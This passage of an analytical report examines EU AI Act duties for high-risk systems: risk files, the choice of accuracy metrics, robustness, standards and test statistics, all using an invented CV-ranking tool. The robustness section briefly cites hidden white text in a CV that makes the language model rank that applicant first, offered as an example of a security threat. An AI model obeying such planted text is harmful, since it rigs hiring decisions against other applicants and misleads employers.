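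The standards bodies don't seem to be setting acceptable risk levels yet. Their draft standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to *AI Risk Management*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. DIN took public comments on the draft until 11 November 2026. If the final standard keeps this approach, two competitors could both follow it while one accepts 5 wrongly rejected applicants a year and the other accepts 50.

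### One entry from start to finish

A file for a real product might have dozens of entries. The Act prescribes no layout, but an entry on two-column CVs could look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool misreads a two-column CV and ranks a qualified applicant below the cut-off. |
| Cause | The text reader goes straight across both columns and mixes up jobs and dates. |
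| People affected | Applicants with two-column CVs, who send about 20,000 of the 200,000 applications a year. They may lose the chance of an interview and would probably never learn why. |
| Measures | Design: a new text reader detects columns. Control: the tool leaves a CV unranked if its dates conflict, and a recruiter reads it. Information: the instructions tell employers never to reject unranked CVs automatically. |
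| Test | 3,000 two-column applications that the engineers did not use in development. The tool ranks each applicant twice, from the original CV and from a correct transcript. If a qualified applicant is above the cut-off with the transcript and below it with the original, that is a failure. |
| Threshold, fixed on 1 June 2027 | No failures, and at most 150 CVs left unranked. |
| Result, 20 September 2027 | No failures, and 90 CVs left unranked. |
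| Residual risk | A failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000 on these CVs, or 20 applicants a year. Recruiters must read about 600 unranked CVs a year. |
| Accepted by | The managing director, on 4 October 2027. |
| Triggers for review | A new version of the text reader, a new language, two confirmed misreadings in a quarter, or a rise in two-column CVs to 15 per cent of applications. |

The limit on unranked CVs is needed because a tool that ranked nobody would otherwise pass with no failures. The residual risk is 1 in 1,000 rather than zero because 3,000 applications are too few to rule out a rare error. Even with no errors in the test, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence.

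The row for the cause is easy to fill in if the company wrote the text reader itself, but harder if it rents a large language model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn Articles 9 to 15 into questions for the makers of such tools. They describe a recruitment system that uses an outside model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up the shortlist. The system's provider is responsible for compliance but may not get the technical information it needs from the model's maker. In the worked entry, the company could still count the misreadings but might have to guess why they happen. It might also miss a trigger for review if the model's maker updated the model without telling it.

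An assessor could establish from the entry that the company thought of the hazard and tried to fix the design before resorting to instructions. If the dates are genuine, the company chose the threshold before it saw the result, so it couldn't have adjusted the threshold to fit. The assessor could also see that a named person accepted the remaining risk. With the test files and the right version of the tool, the assessor could rerun the 3,000 applications to check the result.

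An assessor can't learn from the entry about hazards the company missed, such as scanned CVs. The assessor also can't tell from the table whether the 3,000 applications resemble those that employers receive, or whether recruiters read the unranked CVs. The 20 applicants could be scattered at random or mostly come from one country where a particular template is popular. The managing director's signature is evidence that someone accepted the figure, but not that they were right to accept it.

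### Where the entry goes next

The technical documentation draws on the risk management file in several places. The European Commission's *Annex IV* gives the minimum contents, which include "a detailed description of the risk management system". The documentation must also set out foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk, any trade-offs between the requirements, and test logs and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. Even if a provider took the "description" to mean only an account of its method, most of the entry on two-column CVs would therefore have to appear somewhere, and it is probably simplest to attach the whole file.

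Employers see a smaller part of the file. Under Article 13, the instructions for use must describe known or foreseeable circumstances, including misuse, that could lead to the risks in Article 9. For the CV-ranking tool, they should explain that it may still misread some two-column CVs and what to do with CVs it leaves unranked. If the instructions described the tool as able to read any CV, an assessor who had both the instructions and the file could quickly spot the contradiction.

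The quality management system works at the level of the company. *Article 17*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of the legal text, requires the system's written procedures to cover risk management. A procedure might set out who may accept a residual risk, and forbid the release of a new text reader until someone has reviewed the entry. The file then records what happened when staff followed the procedure for one product.

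The only finished standard, EN 18286:2026, covers this part of the work. The Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). A provider that follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity for its quality system, but not for the risk analysis under Article 9. The provider could have an excellent procedure for approving entries in the file and still approve bad ones.

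The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 11* lets small and medium-sized enterprises, and now also "small mid-caps" with fewer than 750 employees, submit their technical documentation on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and notified bodies must accept. The European Parliament and Council included mid-caps so that growing companies wouldn't suddenly face the same paperwork as large ones. The form shortens the description of the risk management system, but Article 9 has no exemption for small firms, so a company with eight employees still has to anticipate problems such as the two-column CVs.

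Some providers already keep a risk file under another EU law. Article 9(10) allows them to combine it with the AI Act file, and for products in Section A of Annex I, Article 11 requires a single set of technical documentation. The maker of diagnostic software could extend its medical device file to cover the AI Act. That file should already deal with missed tumours, but the maker would also have to assess whether the software misses more of them in some groups of patients, and whether this amounts to discrimination. The provider of the CV-ranking tool has no product safety file to extend, so it has to create a new risk file.

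### Can anyone score harm to a fundamental right?

Companies often estimate risk by scoring probability and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. Suppose the CV-ranking tool often drops the section on hobbies, which scores 5 for probability and 1 for severity. Suppose it also, very rarely, shuts out blind applicants because their software produces files the tool can't read, which scores 1 for probability and 5 for severity. Both hazards get a 5, so a manager working down the list would treat them as equally urgent. Multiplying the scores is also doubtful because nobody has shown that a harm with a severity score of 4 is twice as bad as one with a score of 2.

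Better scales wouldn't satisfy critics who object to scoring rights at all. A 2025 commentary on Oxford Law Blogs described the Act's acceptance of residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". A court hearing a discrimination claim asks whether the employer treated someone unlawfully, not how many other applicants the system treated well. If the tool wrongly rejects 20 people a year at random, that is a quality problem. If all 20 have the same ethnic background, the expected number of lost interviews is the same, but the company may have discriminated unlawfully. Almada and Petit warn in *The EU AI Act* that by mixing product safety law with the protection of fundamental rights, the Act may deliver too little of both.

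One reply is that the Act asks for a combination of probability and severity, which doesn't have to mean multiplying them. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note prepared for the Commission's research department, sets out a method without numerical scores. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the assessor rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on the likelihood and severity of the harm, the number of people exposed to it, and the effort needed to remedy it. The assessor does not average the ratings across rights.

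For the CV-ranking tool, an assessor might rate the risk to data protection as low and the risk of discrimination as high. Averaging the two ratings would make the discrimination look milder. Under Mantelero's method, the discrimination risk remains high, and the provider has to deal with it. The question about putting things right is also useful here, because applicants who don't know that the tool misread their CV can hardly ask for a correction.

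The note is advice for researchers who apply for EU funding, and it states that it "does not constitute official EU guidance". A provider can borrow the method but can't claim that it satisfies Article 9. Choosing a level also still takes judgement, since two sensible people may disagree about whether a lost interview is a medium or a high harm, and a word is harder to check against test results than a number. It may be most practical to count what can be counted, such as misread CVs in each group of applicants, and to rate the harm in words beside the count. Neither would settle whether the outcome was lawful, because accepting a risk of discrimination in the file doesn't make the discrimination legal.

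Under Article 27, some deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain users of credit scoring and insurance systems. A city council that hired staff with the CV-ranking tool would have to do this assessment, but an ordinary private employer would not. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft questionnaire until 15 January 2027. The council knows who applies for its jobs, so it might notice a problem with a local group that a software company elsewhere would miss. But the design is finished by then, so the council can do little more than change how it uses the tool, complain or buy another one.

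### Complete files and poor analysis

A provider can complete every entry in the risk management file and still have a poor risk analysis. The file might list 40 hazards, rate 35 of them as low, and include a signed test report for each, but omit the hazard that will hurt people. A hazard nobody thought of is harder to notice than missing paperwork, especially for the people who wrote the file.

Data protection law already requires a similar exercise. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, organisations must assess the impact of data processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Rijo (2026) reports in *DPIA* that FC Barcelona rated 14 of its 17 risks as low in such an assessment and still received a fine under that article. The club graded its own risks, as the provider of the CV-ranking tool will.

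Inexperience may be as common a cause as self-interest. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts about high-risk AI, and found that many people working in the field don't know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically. People in that position will welcome a form to fill in. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to turn rights assessments into a checklist dangerous. The guide covers deployers' assessments, but its point that the analysis should inform decisions, not justify them afterwards, applies just as well to providers.

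Defenders of the file can answer that Article 9 requires the provider to identify the reasonably foreseeable risks, so a file that omits an obvious one breaks the law, however well presented it is. The Barcelona fine suggests that an authority can penalise an organisation even when it has produced an assessment. A written file also makes poor analysis easier to prove. If the company had received complaints about scanned CVs in 2026 and its 2027 file contains no entry for them, an investigator can compare the two. Without a file, the company could say that it had considered the problem and judged the risk to be small.

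This answer works best after something has gone wrong and an authority has started asking questions. Before sale, under internal control, the quality of the analysis depends mostly on who takes part in it. The preamble to the Act recommends that providers explain their choices of measures and, when relevant, involve experts and outside stakeholders, but Article 9 doesn't require this. A provider could consult outsiders cheaply by asking a few recruiters and applicants, including some with disabilities, to list what might go wrong before they see the provider's own list. If they mention scanned CVs and the file doesn't, the provider has found a gap it would probably have missed by rereading its own entries.

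## How accurate must the system be, and who sets the figure?

The provider of the CV-ranking tool had to choose its own pass mark for two-column CVs because the AI Act does not contain one. It chose no failures in 3,000 applications, as evidence of a failure rate no higher than 1 in 1,000. The four phrases in the Act that come closest to a performance requirement are all relative.

| Provision | Subject | Wording |
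|---|---|---|
| Article 9(8) | Tests | "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" |
| Article 10(3) | Data | "to the best extent possible, free of errors" |
| Article 15(1) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | "an appropriate level" |
| Article 15(4) | Errors and faults | "as resilient as possible" |

### What the four phrases require

Article 9(8), as published by the European Commission, requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds fixed in advance. A metric is what the test measures, such as the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejects. A threshold is the value the system must meet. A probabilistic threshold limits how often something may go wrong, which implies that legislators expected some errors.

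The thresholds must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", but the paragraph doesn't specify who chooses them. Under internal control, the provider sets them.

Under Article 9(6), tests must help the provider find the right measures against risks, and must "ensure" that the system performs consistently and complies with the Act. The first purpose is more realistic. An engineer who sees the tool fail on scanned CVs knows what to fix, but tests on a limited number of cases can hardly ensure consistent performance or compliance.

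Providers may also test in real-world conditions under Article 9(7). An employer could run the CV-ranking tool alongside its recruiters for a season while the recruiters still made the decisions. Under Article 60, a market surveillance authority must approve the plan, the people involved must normally consent, and the provider must be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. The trial can last six months and be extended once, by up to six more.

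Article 10(3) requires training and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The Commission's first draft in 2021 required data to be "free of errors and complete", without qualification. No company could have met that requirement with a collection of real CVs, in which people misspell their employers' names and get their own dates wrong, and legislators softened it. Even a system trained on perfect data can misjudge a new case.

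The European Commission's *Article 15*, which covers the system's performance, contains the two remaining phrases. It also requires the instructions for use to state the accuracy levels and metrics. An employer who buys the tool must therefore be able to find an accuracy figure, but the provider will have chosen both the figure and what it measures.

### What does "appropriate" accuracy mean?

In machine learning, accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. The Act uses the word more broadly. When the Commission asked the European standards bodies to write standards, it defined accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed, and warned against confusing this with statistical accuracy. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition as one starting point and examines what a provider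 has to decide before it can call a system's performance appropriate. The paper found no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court decision that settles the question.

Under the Act, the required level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Annex IV requires the provider to justify its metrics and to document the expected accuracy overall and for the particular groups on which the system is meant to be used.

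Comparison with the state of the art helps identify systems that lag behind. If the best text readers misread one two-column CV in 1,000, a provider whose tool misread one in 100 would struggle to call its accuracy appropriate. The state of the art also changes, so an error rate that was respectable in 2027 might look poor by 2030. But it shows only what engineers can achieve, and if every tool on the market were bad, the best of them would still be state of the art. Whether applicants should have to put up with that tool is a separate question, which the Act leaves to the judgement of residual risk.

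### Two versions with the same accuracy

Suppose the company has two versions of the tool. When a date on a CV is unclear, version A assumes the longer period of employment and version B the shorter. The company tests both on the same 10,000 applications, of which 2,500 come from qualified applicants who belong above the cut-off. All the mistakes come from misread CVs.

| | Version A | Version B |
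|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants ranked above the cut-off | 2,490 | 2,460 |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 10 | 40 |
| Other applicants wrongly ranked above the cut-off | 40 | 10 |
| Other applicants ranked below the cut-off | 7,460 | 7,490 |
| Accuracy (correct decisions out of 10,000) | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Recall (share of qualified applicants who get through) | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Precision (share of those above the cut-off who belong there) | 98.4% | 99.6% |

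Both versions make 50 mistakes, so their accuracy is the same, but version B wrongly rejects four times as many qualified applicants. Over 200,000 applications a year, version B would wrongly reject 800 qualified people and version A 200. A company would choose version A if it reported recall and version B if it reported precision, and its arithmetic would be correct in either case.

The choice of metric is therefore a judgement about which errors matter more. Version A's typical mistake wastes a few minutes of a recruiter's time on an unsuitable CV, while version B's denies an applicant the chance of an interview. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe how a company can make this judgement explicit by multiplying one kind of error by a weight. If a wrongly rejected applicant counts ten times as much as an unsuitable one let through, version A scores 10 × 10 + 40 = 140 penalty points and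 version B scores 40 × 10 + 10 = 410. If both errors count the same, each version scores 50. A company that reports only accuracy has therefore chosen a weight of one, perhaps without noticing.

The company has a commercial reason to prefer version B. Its customers are recruiters, who will complain about unsuitable people at the top of the list but not about good applicants they never saw.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use examples from skin cancer. An app that claimed 99.8 per cent accuracy at detecting melanoma might sound excellent, but melanoma is so rare that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well. Ordinary accuracy also counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary visit to a dermatologist as equal errors, although the missed cancer is far worse. The researchers point out that even assuming there is a suitable way to weight the two errors is contentious,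 because it implies that a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health system.

Selecting a metric is the first of four choices that the paper treats as both technical and moral. The second is how to balance several metrics. Developers often merge precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is 99.0 per cent for both versions of the CV-ranking tool. Because it hides the difference between them, as accuracy does, the paper favours reporting the metrics separately.

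The third is the choice of test data. Developers usually try to keep the proportions of important groups the same in the test data as in the whole data set, but this is difficult when they care about several characteristics at once. Two sexes, five age bands, ten countries of education and two CV layouts make 200 combinations, which leaves an average of 50 applications for each in a test of 10,000. The tool could do well for women overall and for older applicants overall but badly for older women, and nobody would see it in the totals.

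The fourth choice is the threshold. The provider has to decide whether 200 wrongly rejected applicants a year are tolerable, or only 20, and it can't settle that with better statistics.

The argument is persuasive because it relies on little more than the arithmetic in the table, which shows that "how accurate is it?" has more than one correct answer, though these answers aren't necessarily equally defensible. Annex IV requires a justification for the metric, so an assessor could fairly ask why a hiring tool's provider reported only overall accuracy, and "it is the usual metric" would be a weak reply. But neither the Act nor the existing standards prescribe a metric for a given use or the form of the justification.

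### Robust to what?

A company could settle all of this for clean, typed CVs and still sell a tool that fails when someone uploads a photograph of a printed one. The Act deals with this under robustness, a term it doesn't define. Roughly, it means that a system still performs well when conditions are worse than ideal.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) separates robustness from cybersecurity by whether someone intends harm. A crumpled CV that confuses the text reader is a robustness problem, while a line of white text hidden in a CV to make the language model rank it first is a cybersecurity problem. The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but only "resilient" to attackers. The paper suggests that the wording is stricter for errors and faults because a provider has more control over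 those in its own system than over what attackers will try.

Article 15 appears to contradict itself on robustness. Paragraph 1 requires an "appropriate" level, while paragraph 4 requires as much resilience as possible. Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by reading "appropriate" robustness as meaning as much resilience as possible. But they also take account of the system's intended purpose, the state of the art, the need to balance the Act's requirements, and the acceptance of residual risk in Article 9. With these qualifications, paragraph 4 probably requires little more than paragraph 1, though a provider would still find it hard to defend leaving out a cheap and obvious safeguard.

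One such safeguard is a backup, which Article 15 mentions as a way to achieve robustness. The company could run two different text readers and send any CV on which they disagree to a recruiter. Article 15 also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system. For example, if the CV-ranking tool learned from which applicants employers hired, it would get no data showing which of its rejections were mistakes, because nobody would have interviewed those applicants.

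Systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither term. One natural measure of consistency is how much a metric such as accuracy varies over time. By that measure, a tool that was 99.5 per cent accurate every month would be more consistent than one that alternated between 99.9 and 99.1 per cent. But all systems vary a little by chance, and Nolte and colleagues want standards or guidelines to specify how much variation is too much.

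They add that researchers mostly test models, which is a difficulty because the Act regulates the whole system. Besides its ranking model, the CV-ranking tool includes a PDF converter, a text reader and the screen on which recruiters see the list. A model that handles every typing error is of little use if the converter drops the second page of a CV.

The choice of metric also matters for robustness, which developers often measure as the difference between a system's score on clean data and its score on altered data. Suppose version A produced the results in version B's column when given scanned copies of the same 10,000 CVs. Its accuracy would still be 99.5 per cent, so it would be perfectly robust to scanning if the score used were accuracy. But its recall would have fallen from 99.6 to 98.4 per cent, and it would have missed 30 more qualified applicants.

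*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem of robustness into two questions: which aspect of performance has to stay stable, and which disturbances must it withstand? The European standards bodies have adopted a technical report on neural networks that describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no real system does and nobody could test. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that the answers to its two questions depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For text, a tester might change single characters, swap words or alter the style, and for images, add blur, noise or bad weather.

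For the CV-ranking tool, the provider might specify that recall must stay above 99.5 per cent when CVs are scanned, use two columns, give dates in the American order or contain an ordinary number of typing errors. An assessor could check that claim, but not a general claim that the tool is robust. The provider would still have to choose the four disturbances and the figure, because Article 15 sets no parameters, metrics or limits for either.

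### Do standards supply the missing figures?

Under the EU's product rules, the detail is supposed to come from harmonised standards. The Commission requests a standard, a committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafts it, and national members comment and vote on it. The Commission then checks the standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. After that, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

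The European Commission explains in its request for the AI standards that the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A provider that follows only a standard on record-keeping is therefore not presumed to meet the accuracy requirement.

Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption of the first standard, EN 18286:2026, to 12 July 2026. Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 gave it legal effect from 14 October. The standard changes very little for a provider looking for an accuracy figure, because it covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, which says the standard "changes everything," singles out Article 17 of the Act, the provision on quality management systems.

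The standards that might help with performance are further behind.

| Subject | Document | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286:2026 | Published and cited in the Official Journal |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft dated May 2026, open for comment in Germany until 11 November |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project since 4 August |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project since 4 August |
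| Data sets, bias, cybersecurity | Three separate drafts | Not yet published |

Accuracy and robustness were originally to share one document, Part 2 of a series on trustworthy AI. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists accuracy as a separate project, and DIN lists robustness separately too. DIN's catalogue still gives Part 2 its old title, but the summary now describes transparency, and the draft is due in January 2027. The committee presumably has material from the old Part 2 to work with, but the new projects began only 16 months before the rules for the CV-ranking tool apply, and the quality management standard took more than three years from the Commission's first request.

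The position is no better for data, bias and cybersecurity. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists a 2024 technical report on data governance among the committee's major published documents. Technical reports provide information but don't set requirements, so following one brings no presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC have tried to publish standards sooner. Under a decision described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they can skip the final vote on a standard if members approve the draft at the comment stage, and deal with the comments in the next version. They call the measure exceptional and temporary. If a consumer group objected that the draft accuracy standard let providers pick any metric, the first edition could be published without fixing the problem.

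None of these documents seems likely to contain the missing figure. The draft on risk management leaves acceptable levels to the provider. The accuracy draft isn't specific to any sector and covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project that supports standards experts. A document that covers both lift doors and job applications can hardly set one error rate for both. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also expect the standard to set out how to select, measure and document metrics, and to leave the moral choices to providers and eventually the authorities.

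A standard of that kind could make it harder for an authority to challenge the company's figure. Suppose the company follows every step, documents its reasons and settles on a failure rate of 1 in 100. If the Commission has cited the standard for the accuracy requirement, the tool is presumed to conform to that requirement. An authority that thought 1 in 100 far too many could still act, but it would have to show that the company had broken the law despite following the standard in full.

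### Who writes the standards?

The people who draft a standard can influence the result without setting a number. If they recommended overall accuracy as the usual metric for tools that select people, versions A and B would look equally good in every file. It would therefore be useful to know who they are and who employs them.

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the AI committee and the minutes of one of its working groups. The department responsible replied in August that it didn't hold documents showing the affiliations and didn't receive the minutes directly. By then Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work, and that rules with legal effect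 should not come from a process the public cannot see.

The group relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing four such standards, mostly on toy safety. As Tamponi and colleagues point out, copyright still restricts access to standards, so an applicant who wanted to know which rules the CV-ranking tool followed might have to pay to read them.

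In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standardisation as a private activity, driven by the market and based on consensus. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen staff reviewed all the drafts. The Commission assesses the finished standards itself instead of relying on outside consultants as it had in other fields. Parliament and the member states can also object to a standard after publication. But as long as a standard follows the law and fits the Act's requirements, the Commission believes it has no power to interfere in the technical content.

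That position is reasonable for the diameter of a bolt, but less so for accuracy, where a choice that looks technical can determine whether 200 or 800 people lose an interview. Checking that the draft "fits" a requirement as open as "appropriate" would also leave the drafters a lot of discretion.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the case summary in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged it to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. The headline the Ombudsman published two days later, *Commission asked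 to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions only this request.

An Ombudsman's suggestions aren't binding, and the decision doesn't make the experts' names and employers public. But drafting of the accuracy and robustness standards restarted only recently, so greater openness could still affect the documents that matter most for the CV-ranking tool.

### Should somebody set a number?

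The best argument for letting providers set the figures is that high-risk systems differ so much. An error rate of one in 1,000 may be tolerable when ranking job applicants but would be disastrous if it meant lift doors closing on passengers. Even among hiring tools, the right balance between missing good candidates and accepting weak ones may differ between a hospital that needs to find every qualified surgeon and a supermarket with 5,000 applicants for shelf-stacking jobs. Researchers haven't agreed on acceptable error rates across such different fields. A figure fixed in law would also soon be out of date, and a company whose tool already met it would have less reason to improve.

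Another argument is that market pressure will make systems accurate enough. Nolte and colleagues quote the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which assumed that a company "would anyway have to ensure that their product actually works". The assessment still favoured legal requirements, so that "substandard operators" would have to improve. The market argument is particularly weak for hiring tools, because the people harmed by version B's mistakes don't buy the product.

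One argument against letting providers set the threshold is that a company would then decide how much harm strangers must accept for its customers' convenience. It may decide conscientiously, but applicants have no say. Enforcement also becomes harder, because an inspector who measures a failure rate of 1 in 300 has to argue about what "appropriate" means before addressing whether the tool complies.

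EU product law can set performance figures. For tests that screen donated blood for HIV antibodies, the Commission's common specifications require a specificity of at least 99.5 per cent, so at most 5 in 1,000 uninfected donors may test positive. They also prescribe how many donors the manufacturer must test. The AI Act likewise empowers the Commission to adopt common specifications.

Setting an accuracy figure is easier for blood tests in one important respect, because laboratories can establish whether a donor is infected, whereas nobody can establish which applicant would have been the best accountant. A legal figure for how well a tool picks employees would therefore rest on somebody's opinion of what makes a good employee. Misreading is more like the blood test, since anyone can compare the tool's record with the CV and see whether it recorded eight years as eight months.

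A sensible first step for hiring tools might be to standardise the metric and leave the threshold open. At present, one provider can advertise 99.5 per cent accuracy and another 98.4 per cent recall, and an employer can't tell that both figures describe version B. A standard for recruitment could require every provider to report how many qualified applicants per 1,000 its tool wrongly rejects because of misread CVs, with separate figures for the main groups. This would be in line with Tamponi and colleagues' proposal for general standards with more specific ones beneath them, supported by a shared set of tests that experts keep up to date.

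Such a standard would take years to write, and companies would argue over who counts as qualified. But they would have to do so in a committee, where a trade union or a disability group might be present. Today each company can decide this alone and record the answer in its own file.

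## How much reliability can a test demonstrate?

Suppose the provider of the CV-ranking tool sets a maximum failure rate of 1 in 1,000 applications. To check whether the tool meets this limit, the provider can run it on a large number of applications and count the failures. If there are many failures, the provider can estimate the rate from them, but a result of no failures is harder to interpret. A tool that fails on 1 application in 2,000 will complete a test of 1,000 applications without a failure more often than not.

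### Why testing cannot show that errors are absent

At a NATO conference in Rome in October 1969, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". *Edsger W. Dijkstra*, an online collection of quotations, lists this as possibly the earliest documented use of the phrase. Dijkstra made the point more sharply in a 1972 essay, and programmers have quoted it since.

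Reading 3,000 CVs correctly doesn't prove that the tool never misreads one, because it might misread the next. The claim covers every CV that anyone could write, so a single misreading would disprove it.

Engineers can learn more from testing a bridge than from testing software, because a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will also carry 30, while software that passes one test may still fail a seemingly easier one. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that software failures come from particular, non-obvious combinations of events, and seldom from an excess of some identifiable stress. A text reader could handle "March 2019" and "May 2019" and still fail on "Sept. 2019" because of the full stop.

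Dijkstra knew of an exception. The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester can prove a function is correct by trying every possible input, if there are finitely many. An engineer can check all twelve valid inputs to the part of the tool that turns the numbers 1 to 12 into month names in a minute. But there are more than 10^71 ways to fill a single line of 50 characters with lower-case letters and spaces, so nobody will ever try every CV.

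An employer doesn't need a tool that never fails, only one that fails rarely enough. A finite test can support that more modest claim.

### What a test without failures shows

If the tool fails on 1 application in 100, it has a 99 per cent chance of handling any one application correctly. Its chance of handling two in a row correctly is 0.99 × 0.99, and its chance of handling 300 in a row correctly is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. A tool that bad would seldom get through 300 applications without a failure, so if the company's tool does, the company has fairly good evidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100.

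The same reasoning works for any number of cases. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n, this bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. The bound is about 1 in 100 after 300 test cases without a failure, and about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000.

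| Upper confidence bound | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Failures still possible among 200,000 applications a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 20 |

The 3,000 applications in the risk management file all had two-column CVs. Suppose the company draws another 3,000 at random from everything employers receive, and again finds no failures. The bound is just under 1 in 1,000, so the result is still compatible with about 200 wrongly rejected applicants a year. The test can't show whether the real number is 150, 5 or zero, and a brochure that advertised "zero errors in 3,000 applications" would mislead most readers.

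Improving the bound tenfold takes ten times as many cases. The tool reads a CV in seconds, but someone has to make a correct transcript of each CV and decide whether the applicant was qualified. If that takes ten minutes per CV, 2,995 applications take about 500 hours of work, and 29,956 take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three years for one person.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent of one another, the tool stays the same throughout, and the applications in the test resemble those in real use.

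"95 per cent confidence" means that a tool with a failure rate above the bound would pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95 per cent probability that the failure rate is below the bound. To calculate that probability, the company would need an assumption, made before the test, about how low the failure rate was likely to be.

Littlewood and Strigini use an assumption chosen to represent near-complete ignorance of a system's reliability before testing. Under that assumption, a system that has run for a time t₀ without failure has a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of surviving a further time t. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will last another 1,000.

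Roughly the same formula works for applications instead of hours. After 3,000 clean applications, the tool has an even chance of handling the next 3,000 without failure, but only a 1.5 per cent chance of handling a year's 200,000. For a 95 per cent chance of a clean year, the company would have to test 3.8 million applications without a failure, as many as its customers receive in 19 years.

### How often good systems fail the test

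A test that allows no failures needs the fewest cases to demonstrate a given failure rate, but good systems often fail it. Suppose the tool's true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, which is twice as good as required. Its chance of handling 2,995 applications without failure is 0.9995^2995, or about 22 per cent, so it would fail the test nearly four times out of five. Even a tool ten times as good as required would fail about a quarter of the time.

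If the tool fails once during testing, the company can still support the same claim of 1 in 1,000, but it needs about 4,740 cases instead of 2,995. With two failures it needs about 6,300. The company should decide before it starts how many failures it will allow, because extending the test after each failure gives a bad tool extra chances to pass.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli use the standard terms "producer's risk" for the chance that a test rejects a good system and "consumer's risk" for the chance that it accepts a bad one. Suppose a tool must complete 2,995 test cases without a failure. A tool that fails on 1 application in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of being accepted, which is the consumer's risk. A tool that fails on only 1 in 2,000 has a 78 per cent chance of being rejected,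 which is the producer's risk.

A longer test can reduce both. If the company used about 19,500 applications and allowed up to 12 failures, a tool with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still pass only about 5 per cent of the time, but a tool with half that failure rate would pass about 81 per cent of the time. This test takes more than six times as much work. A company confident that its tool is far better than required can save money with the short test. A company whose tool is only slightly better will probably fail the short test and may be tempted to try again.

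### How a small group can suffer all the failures

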